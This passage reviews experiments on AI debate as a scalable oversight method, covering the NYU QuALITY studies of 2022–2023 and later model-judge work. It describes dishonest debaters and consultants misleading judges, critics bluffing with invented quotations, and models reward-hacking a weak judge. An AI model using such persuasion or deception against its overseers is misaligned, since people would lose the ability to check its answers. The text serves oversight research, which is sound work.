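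Another commenter, A Ray, asked where one-turn debate might work well. Bowman had no particular reason for optimism, but suggested fairly simple questions, where a writer could set out a complete argument and any flaws would be easy to see. Few questions about these stories are like that, though the one about the bounty hunters comes close.

After the two-turn results, Bowman returned to the thread to report that they were negative too. The group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", and not in a setting that limited both time and discussion. It planned a broader search of other settings, in which it would try to find failures quickly. (It did go back to the same stories in 2023, with a different design.)

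Christiano said it would be significant if debate failed when it went on for as long as the question required. The two-turn result does not show this, because the NYU group added only a single round of rebuttals as a quick check. The result did give some reason to expect that longer debates in this format would not be worth the effort.

### What happens when AI systems explain their advice

Researchers who study decision support had already found a similar problem. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations with 1,626 people on three tasks. Explanations had seemed to help in earlier studies, where the AI system was usually much more accurate than the people, who could improve just by following it. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the system were about equally accurate. The system's recommendations improved people's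 accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it significantly more than showing a simple confidence score. People who saw explanations accepted more of the system's advice whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One task resembled a single-turn debate and used logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. One of the researchers shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences, then wrote matching arguments for the wrong answers. Participants who saw arguments for the system's top two answers did not do significantly better than those who saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, with about 100 people in each group. All of these participants could read the whole question, so the failure can't be explained by an unread story.

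The exception was book reviews, where explaining the system's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5 points when the prediction was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone found easy, so they could probably see that the explanation did not fit. This agrees with Fok's view that explanations are useful only when people can check the answer.

Newer studies with much more capable language models have found similar results. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people predictions about students' grades or strangers' incomes. Some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word to discourage skimming. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, and those who read them followed both correct and incorrect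 predictions more often.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject incorrect advice; the rejection rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) analysed ten datasets and concluded that people cannot tell correct from incorrect advice well enough. In all ten, accuracy was higher when a person and an AI system judged independently and a second person settled any disagreement.

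### Arguments for both sides

In most of these experiments, people heard only one side. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared one-sided explanations with two-sided ones, which they likened to a single-turn debate. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Depending on their group, they saw the claim alone, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, or the paragraphs together with the verdict and explanation.

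The table shows accuracy on claims where ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and on claims where it was wrong.

| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

The verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so people with two-sided arguments were right roughly 69% of the time overall. That is about 10 points more than people who saw only the claim, but a few points less than people who read the paragraphs. The same arguments can therefore look helpful compared with no information but useless compared with the source text. The 2022 studies made only the second, harder comparison.

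There are two reasons for caution. Each group had only 16 people, so the differences between the paragraphs and the two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT also sometimes gave the answer away by reaching the same conclusion in both arguments, even though the researchers had asked it to defend opposite sides. Paid human writers would hardly ever do this, but about 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgments mentioned such agreement.

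Recchia and colleagues also tested arguments for both answers, which half of their participants read before chatting with the model. These participants' final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly greater. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, mainly because they deferred to it less. On average, they multiplied the odds on the model's answer by about 3 during the task, while the others multiplied them by about 5. However, their final probabilities were less accurate overall than the others'.

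In both experiments, two-sided arguments helped mostly by correcting people's excessive trust in a single adviser. The 2022 judges never received a recommendation, so they had no such trust to correct. The arguments could only help them judge which side was right, and people seem to find that difficult even with competent arguments and plenty of time.

Debate can help judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19 for three rounds, and judges could question either debater. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side instead, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Because the debates combined several rounds with questions from the judge, we can't tell which feature helped. The evidence alone might also have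 helped as much, since no group read the source material without a debate.

### Which explanations have the most support

Judges' access to the story is the best-supported explanation. It fits the results of both 2022 studies, including the benefit of the snippets, and the fact-checking experiments show that a written explanation may add little once people can read the evidence. Access explains why the arguments could add less, but not why they did not help at all when judges were still wrong a quarter of the time.

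The best candidate explanation for the rest of the lack of benefit is that misleading claims were not really challenged. Adding one unanswered reply did not help, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely, but neither study let judges ask questions or writers defend their arguments.

The third explanation is the difficulty of arguing from subtext and scattered clues. The raters saw this difficulty in the arguments themselves, and Barnes had encountered it independently, so it probably affected some questions. It would have to affect most of them to explain the whole result.

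Careless judging is a less likely explanation, because better judges were more accurate but did not benefit more from the arguments. It is still unclear whether the judges were selected or trained for the right skill. Distrust of the arguments has even less support, since most judges said they used the arguments and still did no better. Lack of time has the least support of the six explanations. It is the only one the researchers varied directly while keeping the rest of the task the same, and extra time did not make the arguments useful.

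## The interactive design that followed in 2023

The NYU group began piloting a new kind of debate in autumn 2022, around the time the two-turn paper came out. The main experiment ran from February to August 2023. Michael and colleagues kept the science-fiction stories and the same question dataset but changed most other parts of the format.

| | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Interactive (2023) |
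|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to five minutes per judgment | Only the snippets that debaters reveal |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Until the judge ends the debate |
| Judge's part | Chooses an answer | Chooses an answer or abstains | Questions the debaters and gives probabilities |
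| Who argues | Freelance writers | Freelance writers, with new ones for the second round | Mostly competitive student debaters |
| Comparison | Snippets without arguments, or the passage alone | Snippets without arguments | One adviser instead of two debaters |

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues suspected that the 2022 judges had learned so much from skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments. Hiding the passage made judges rely on the debaters. The researchers also thought this setup was closer to the situation they cared about, in which a person supervises a system that knows far more than the person can look up.

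A speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of snippets. The software highlighted each snippet so the judge knew it was genuine. The average story had about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of it per round. By the end of a typical debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before the opening statements. They started close to chance, whereas judges in the single-turn study were right about two thirds of the time with the passage alone. Debaters in the interactive design could therefore contribute much more.

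### Debates with no fixed end

Writers in the two-turn study knew that nobody would answer their counter-arguments. In the new format, the judge decided after each round whether to continue, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. Michael and colleagues hoped this risk would keep debaters honest even in debates that turned out to be short. The risk was only a deterrent, because the last speeches before the judge ended the debate still went unanswered.

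Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, so neither could frame the question first, and the dishonest debater had to invent a story without knowing what the honest one would say. The judge saw the opening statements only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. After that, the debaters took turns, which made the debate easier to follow.

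### What happened when the judge stayed silent

The researchers were the participants in the first pilots. In one version, the judge only read, and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes misunderstood something basic about the story without anyone noticing.

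These debates also often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who had not read the story. Michael and colleagues compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know. They explain why they changed the design, but they do not report how accurate judges were in the pilots, so we don't know how much the change helped.

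In the final version, the judge wrote comments or questions before each new round and gave a probability for each answer. The debaters could see both, so they knew what the judge had misunderstood and which points still needed work.

One of Michael and colleagues' examples is a debate about the story *The Cool War*. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

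The dishonest debater opened with a genuine quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later report that the Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The judge overlooked part of this evidence and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability.

After the second round, the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the correct answer. The judge then asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation about the sale. The honest debater produced a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater quoted as much of the conversation as the limit allowed, including the moment Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

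A judge who had to decide after the opening statements would probably have chosen the distractor. The questions drew out decisive evidence from both sides, including the side it hurt. But this is one debate, picked by the researchers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Charging the judge for extra rounds

Debates without a fixed length create a new problem, because debaters can reveal more of the story in every round. As Bowman explained in the 2023 talk, a long enough debate would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge could read that and ignore the arguments. Michael and colleagues therefore made each extra round cost the judge a little:

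score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

In this formula, p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A perfect score is 0. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, and one who finishes 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6 before any penalty for length. Judges get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

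In the debate about Pashkov, the judge continued twice and ended at 99%:

log₂(0.99) − 0.05 × 2 ≈ −0.11

Stopping after the opening statements, with 30% on the correct answer, would have given a score of about −1.74.

A judge has to decide whether to continue without knowing how the next round will turn out. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer and is right to be that sure. The expected score from stopping is:

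0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.47

At 92%, the expected score would be −0.40. Michael and colleagues used this case to set the penalty at 0.05, so that a rise of only two percentage points, worth about 0.07, would more than offset it.

But a judge can't count on becoming more confident, because the next round might reveal a problem with the preferred answer. Suppose there is an 89% chance that it raises the judge's confidence to 95% and an 11% chance that it lowers it to 50%. The expected score before the charge is then:

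0.89 × (−0.29) + 0.11 × (−1) ≈ −0.37

Continuing gains the judge about 0.10, twice the penalty for doing so. If the judge expects to stay at 90% whatever the debaters write, stopping is better.

The researchers paid judges by the hour, so scores affected only a participant's place on a leaderboard. Debaters' scores depended on the probability the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. A length penalty would have let a debater who expected to lose score higher by losing quickly.

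### Harder questions and trained debaters

Michael and colleagues used only questions from QuALITY's hard subset that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They also required that these readers had marked the question as needing more than one or two sentences of context, to avoid questions that a debater could settle with a single snippet. For the distractor, they used the wrong option that these readers had most often called the most tempting.

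These filters could have made debate either harder or easier. Removing questions that one snippet could settle took away some of the honest side's easiest wins, but requiring every reader to agree should have removed some of the debatable questions that had caused trouble in 2022. Even so, debaters surveyed afterward rated the official answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

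The researchers wanted the strongest debaters they could find, to stand in for capable future AI systems. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. Bowman said that law students would have worked as well, but debaters were easy to hire and excited about the project.

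The debaters also served as judges, so the judges differed from those in 2022 as much as the debaters did. A judge in 2023 had usually tried to defend wrong answers and knew some of the tricks. The group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and Bowman described participants coming in for several hours a week over several months. The 2022 judges had feedback and some practice, but far less preparation overall.

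### Debate against a single adviser

To measure what an opponent adds, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison condition called consultancy, in which the judge questioned one adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time. The judge knew which answer the adviser was defending, but not whether it was correct. Advisers could write twice as much per round as each debater, so both conditions had the same total length limit.

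Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. When a consultant defended the wrong answer to the question about Pashkov, the judge chose it.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates took an average of 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, though each round of debate contained about 30% more text. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by stopping immediately at 50% confidence.

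In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Like the single-turn judges, these judges saw no rebuttals, but they also didn't have the story. Stopping early may not have caused all of these mistakes, since judges may also have stopped early in many debates that they got right. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which was the most common problem in that format.

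The researchers also tried GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, as the debater and the consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding figure for human debaters or consultants. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared.

### How strong the evidence is

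One reader objected online that the main result was statistically weak. The study had four settings, and the researchers reported a significant difference in accuracy between only one pair, with a p-value not far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. The published percentages fit 130 correct judgments out of 154 for debate and 71 out of 96 for consultancy, and those counts give a p-value of 0.043. With one fewer correct judgment for debate, its accuracy would still round to 84%, but the p-value would be 0.059. The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points.

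Julian Michael replied that the team's primary comparison was between human debate and human consultancy, and that the team had expected in advance to see a clear difference there. If so, the other pairs are less of a concern, although the estimate is no more precise. Michael would have liked more data, but each debate took about two hours of people's time. Michael also argued that the study was likely to understate the benefits of debate, because a story that takes half an hour to read creates only a small expertise gap.

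A co-author added that more careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, while those in consultancies seemed harder to prevent. The co-author and Michael had together judged 36 of the debates and got every one right. This suggests that a very careful judge can do well, but these two judges had also helped to design the experiment. In the other 118 debates, accuracy was about 80%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 74% for consultancy, because the same two people also judged some of the consultancies. When Michael and colleagues controlled for differences between judges, the result remained only just significant (p = 0.0487).

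Practice may also explain part of the gap. The team started collecting debates in February but did not develop consultancy until June. When regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants. Rahman and colleagues also found that debate did better than consultancy, by 4 to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

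### A different question from the one asked in 2022

The 2022 studies tested whether adding arguments to the snippets helped judges, while the 2023 study compared two advocates with one. Judges in the 2023 study received both arguments and snippets in every condition, so it did not measure how well they would have done with the snippets alone.

Suppose that judges who saw only the snippets from the debates would also have been right 84% of the time. The arguments would then have added nothing, just as in 2022, and debate would still have beaten consultancy by 10 points. If those judges would have been right only 65% of the time, the arguments would have added 19 points. The 2023 results are compatible with both possibilities. (Even a snippets-only condition would not fully separate the two, because debaters chose many of the snippets in response to arguments and questions.)

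Consultancy is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Michael considered it a reasonably strong baseline here, because a persistent judge could keep questioning the adviser and was hard to deceive. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

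Judges in debates were more accurate than judges in consultancies even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%), so the amount of evidence does not explain why debate did better. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need to quote less because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent can't refute it. But judges in debates also saw snippets chosen by both sides, which may have helped regardless of any rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later separated these effects by showing judges two consultants who never respond to each other.

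We cannot tell which of the changes since 2022 mattered. Michael and colleagues credit the hidden passage, the open-ended length and the judge's questions, but they changed all three together, along with the comprehension questions and the participants. Only the debaters' skill varied within the new format. Replacing human debaters with GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Separating the effects of the other changes required experiments that varied one feature at a time.

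Comparing accuracy across years does not settle the question either, because the 2023 questions had passed stricter filters and the 2023 judges had much more training. Michael and colleagues themselves warn against the comparison. Judges in the two-turn study who had the story and the snippets were right 81 to 83% of the time when they answered, close to the 84% that judges reached in 2023 without the story. This might mean that a good interactive debate can replace several minutes of searching.

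They also wrongly say that judges in both 2022 studies had 90 seconds with the passage. That was true only of the single-turn study, so anyone relying on the 2023 description could miss that Parrish and colleagues had already tried giving judges more time.

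## Later tests of rounds, judge questions and hidden passages

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several features of debate at once, including the number of rounds, the judge's questions and access to the story. Later experiments did more to test these features separately. Most used language models as debaters, and many also used a model as the judge. Researchers can run thousands of such debates for the cost of a few human ones, but people may not respond to arguments as models do.

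### One round or several

Arnesen and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came closest to repeating both 2022 formats with models. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judges' verdicts, and it saw only the parts of the story the debaters quoted. It was equally accurate whether each side made a single speech or also made a second one after reading the opponent's first.

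They also compared the two-turn debate with formats in which neither side could reply to the other:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, assigned the correct answer half of the time | 68% |
| One adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One adviser for each answer, with their speeches side by side | 75% |
| Two-turn debate | 77% |

The judge scored nine points higher with a debate than with a single adviser, and seven of those points came before the debaters replied to each other. Replies account for at most the other two points, and may not account even for those, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the advisers had not.

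Either the debaters' replies were poor or the judge made no use of good ones, and the experiment doesn't show which. One sample debate is about why a family is travelling together. In their second speeches, the debaters accuse each other of misinterpreting a character's words, and a judge who can't read the story has no easy way to tell which accusation is fair.

Stronger debaters did not make extra rounds more useful. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another model picked the most persuasive. When debates ran for up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after the first or second round. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo,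 got significantly worse. Khan and colleagues suspect that the honest side often failed to find the best quotations, which let the other side become more persuasive as the debate went on.

Elasky and colleagues tested debates about programming problems and logic puzzles with and without rebuttals. One model defended a proposed solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A model judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

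Rebuttals did help in one training experiment, but only after the researchers had handicapped the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. A model trained this way can learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problems. Adding a critic reduced this, but in preliminary experiments, also adding a rebuttal did not help further.

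The researchers then switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts were most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. Solution accuracy followed the same order. With this weak judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, the judge seemed to go back to checking the mathematics, although the replies relied heavily on capital letters and accusations.

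In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then measured how often the solutions that did best with a model judge were correct. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved it further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Rebuttals may have helped more here than in Elasky and colleagues' experiments because the judge, much like the weakened Gemini judge, had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The main results come from only 28 questions, so the differences between tasks are uncertain.

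Rebuttals may matter mainly when a judge can't check the claims. That could help explain why they didn't help in the two-turn study, where judges had up to five minutes to look things up. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in both QuALITY experiments with models had no access to the story and still gained nothing from a second round. The theoretical case for more rounds assumes perfect debaters, and these debaters were far from perfect.

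All of these judges were models. For people, Khan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from the mistakes of their human judges, who chose the wrong answer in 12% of three-round debates. In 26% of those debates, the honest side had not responded adequately to its opponent. If better replies had rescued every one of them, accuracy would have risen by:

0.26 × 12 ≈ 3 points

The honest side chose its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, so better quotations could have raised accuracy by about 8 points. Some of these debates also had weak rebuttals, so we can't add the possible gains from fixing each problem, but better quotations could have helped more than better rebuttals.

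### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues tested whether letting judges ask questions improves their accuracy, using 21 paid human judges and 47 questions about the stories. In the static version, the judge read a finished three-round debate, while in the interactive version, the judge could question the debaters between rounds. Accuracy was identical in the two versions. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards what is still unclear.

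The experiment produced 953 judgments across four formats: debate and consultancy, each in a static and an interactive version. If the formats had equal shares, each kind of debate had about 240 judgments. At 88% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds is:

√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points

Questions could therefore have helped or hurt by about 6 points without the experiment detecting it, or by somewhat more if we account for the repeated people and stories.

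Letting the judge question the debaters did not help model judges in either of two studies. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters in debates about 400 stories, and all three models that judged the transcripts were less accurate than with static debates, which have no judge questions. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of judge questions in a preliminary check with one of their models, and left them out of the main experiments.

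In a debate, the opponent may already bring out most of what a judge's questions would. The opponent has read the story and has a reason to mention whatever the other side left out. When model judges heard only one adviser, they became more accurate over more rounds of questioning, and advisers defending wrong answers became less persuasive. The honest side had failed to address a concern of the judge's in only 5% of the debates that human judges got wrong, though that figure includes debates in which the judge could not ask questions.

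Questioning a dishonest adviser also had limits. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the adviser withheld key evidence and the judge's questions did not bring it out. The judge could not tell whether the adviser was hiding evidence or had none to reveal.

These results weaken the idea that the 2022 debates failed because judges could not ask questions. They don't rule it out, because the judges had only two chances to ask and language models wrote the replies. In the 2023 study, a judge could keep questioning experienced human debaters for as long as it seemed worthwhile.

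Questions clearly helped in another setting. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people with five minutes to search a QuALITY text raised their accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8% by questioning a language model. They had four answers to choose from, so these scores look lower than they would in a debate study. If we assume, as before, that a person either finds the answer or guesses, the equivalent scores with two answers are:

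- **Without the model:** 0.315 + 0.685 × 0.50 ≈ 0.66
- **With the model:** 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.50 ≈ 0.85

The baseline accuracy is almost the same as in the single-turn study, where snippets and arguments together raised it from about 67% to 71%. People who have the text can evidently still gain a lot from help, so access to the story was not enough on its own to make the 2022 arguments useless.

But unlike a debater, the model had no opponent and no assigned answer to defend. It gave its own answer, which was right more often than not, so its opinion was useful evidence. In a debate, each answer has an advocate whether or not it is correct, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that an answer has one. Bowman and colleagues describe chatting with the model as a "trivial baseline strategy", and they did not test how people would do if the model tried to mislead them. The averages also come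 from only four people.

### Hiding the passage

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge could not open the story at all. Debaters could quote from it, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. The table shows how accurate judges were with different kinds of help:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
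| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimated) |

The last human figure is an estimate based on QuALITY's own readers. The 60% comes from a later experiment with 24 different questions, so the comparison is slightly inexact. But accuracy in static debates stayed between 86 and 92% across several batches of questions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a 28-point gain.

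Khan and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy with no help) ÷ (accuracy with the full story − accuracy with no help)

Debate achieved about 62% of the possible improvement for the model judge, or (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48). For people, it achieved at least 80%, if those who read the whole story would score no more than 95%. In the single-turn study, judges started from about 67% because they could search the story, and the snippets and arguments together achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement.

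Judges who relied on the debaters also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. In static debates, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. In the two-turn study, judges who saw arguments and were encouraged to abstain answered 78% of the time, and about 83% of those answers were right. The two studies recorded confidence differently, so this is only a rough comparison.

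*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. On reading comprehension with a hidden text, debate helped again. On mathematics, programming and logic, the judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had greater ability but no extra information. Debate did not consistently do better on these tasks than letting the judge answer alone.

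Elasky and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that some of debate's gains come from retrieving evidence, not from better checking of claims. A judge who has not seen the story lacks facts, so almost any method that shows them the right paragraph will help. The 2022 judges could look for that paragraph themselves, so the debaters had to improve the judges' reasoning as well, which is harder. Arnesen and colleagues' results fit this account. As their debaters trained to win, they quoted almost twice as many words, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points.

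Debate can still help a judge who sees everything. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. A critic can show that a program is wrong by naming an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that one case. The question about the bounty hunters allowed a similar check, but few questions about the stories do.

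For the other two pairs, having a critic made the judge check less. In a sample of its correct verdicts, one judge checked the solution for itself 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarized what the critic had said. People in the fact-checking experiment described earlier likewise opened fewer documents when they had a written explanation.

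The 2022 judges had partial access to the evidence, which may have done more harm than it seems. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which an honest and a dishonest model argued before a smaller model whose knowledge of the subject varied. As the title indicates, a limited ability to verify claims can make oversight worse. Something similar may have happened with the question about Si Pond, where a quick search seemed to support the wrong answer.

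### Quotations without arguments

In the single-turn study, judges did best with snippets without arguments. Khan and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison with the story hidden, using GPT-4-Turbo as both the debaters and the judge. The debaters could only quote from the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third.

The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations. Adding arguments made the dishonest side more persuasive and lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. The researchers still used arguments with quotations in their main experiments because they considered this format more natural for people to read.

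This is the strongest later evidence that judges' ability to search the story was not the only reason the 2022 arguments failed. Hiding the story makes quotations much more valuable because they are the judge's only source of facts, but it did not make the commentary on them useful to this judge.

Explaining what the evidence was supposed to show did not help, either in 2022 or here. This result does not count against debate in general, because two opponents still chose the quotations to persuade the judge.

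No human judges took part in this comparison. However, 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. People might still need an explanation of why a line from an unfamiliar story matters, though the 2022 judges could often work this out by clicking on a snippet and reading the text around it.

In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference beyond the text. Barnes had warned about both problems in 2022. Both arose even though Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

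### Debates with no text to quote

Some recent experiments with human judges have used no hidden text. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. People's accuracy rose 16 points to 57.6% with debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51% to 49%.

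Arguments can therefore help people who know little about a subject and have no source to consult. But the gain is less impressive because these people began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debates and 53 after. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47 to 68%, which includes 50%, so the debates may have done little more than make people abandon a mistaken belief.

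Carro and colleagues also tried model judges, with inconsistent results. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance. Across studies, neither people nor models are consistently more accurate judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 12 points more accurate than their model judge. But in Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, models that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

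The finding that quotations work better without arguments comes from a single model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which tended to favour longer arguments and to be overconfident. The human judges in the same project were underconfident. The single-turn study compared quotations with and without arguments using human judges, but it let them search the story. Khan and colleagues hid the story but used a model judge for this comparison. To test whether arguments help people who depend entirely on the debaters, researchers would need to hide the story from human judges and give some of them only the quotations.
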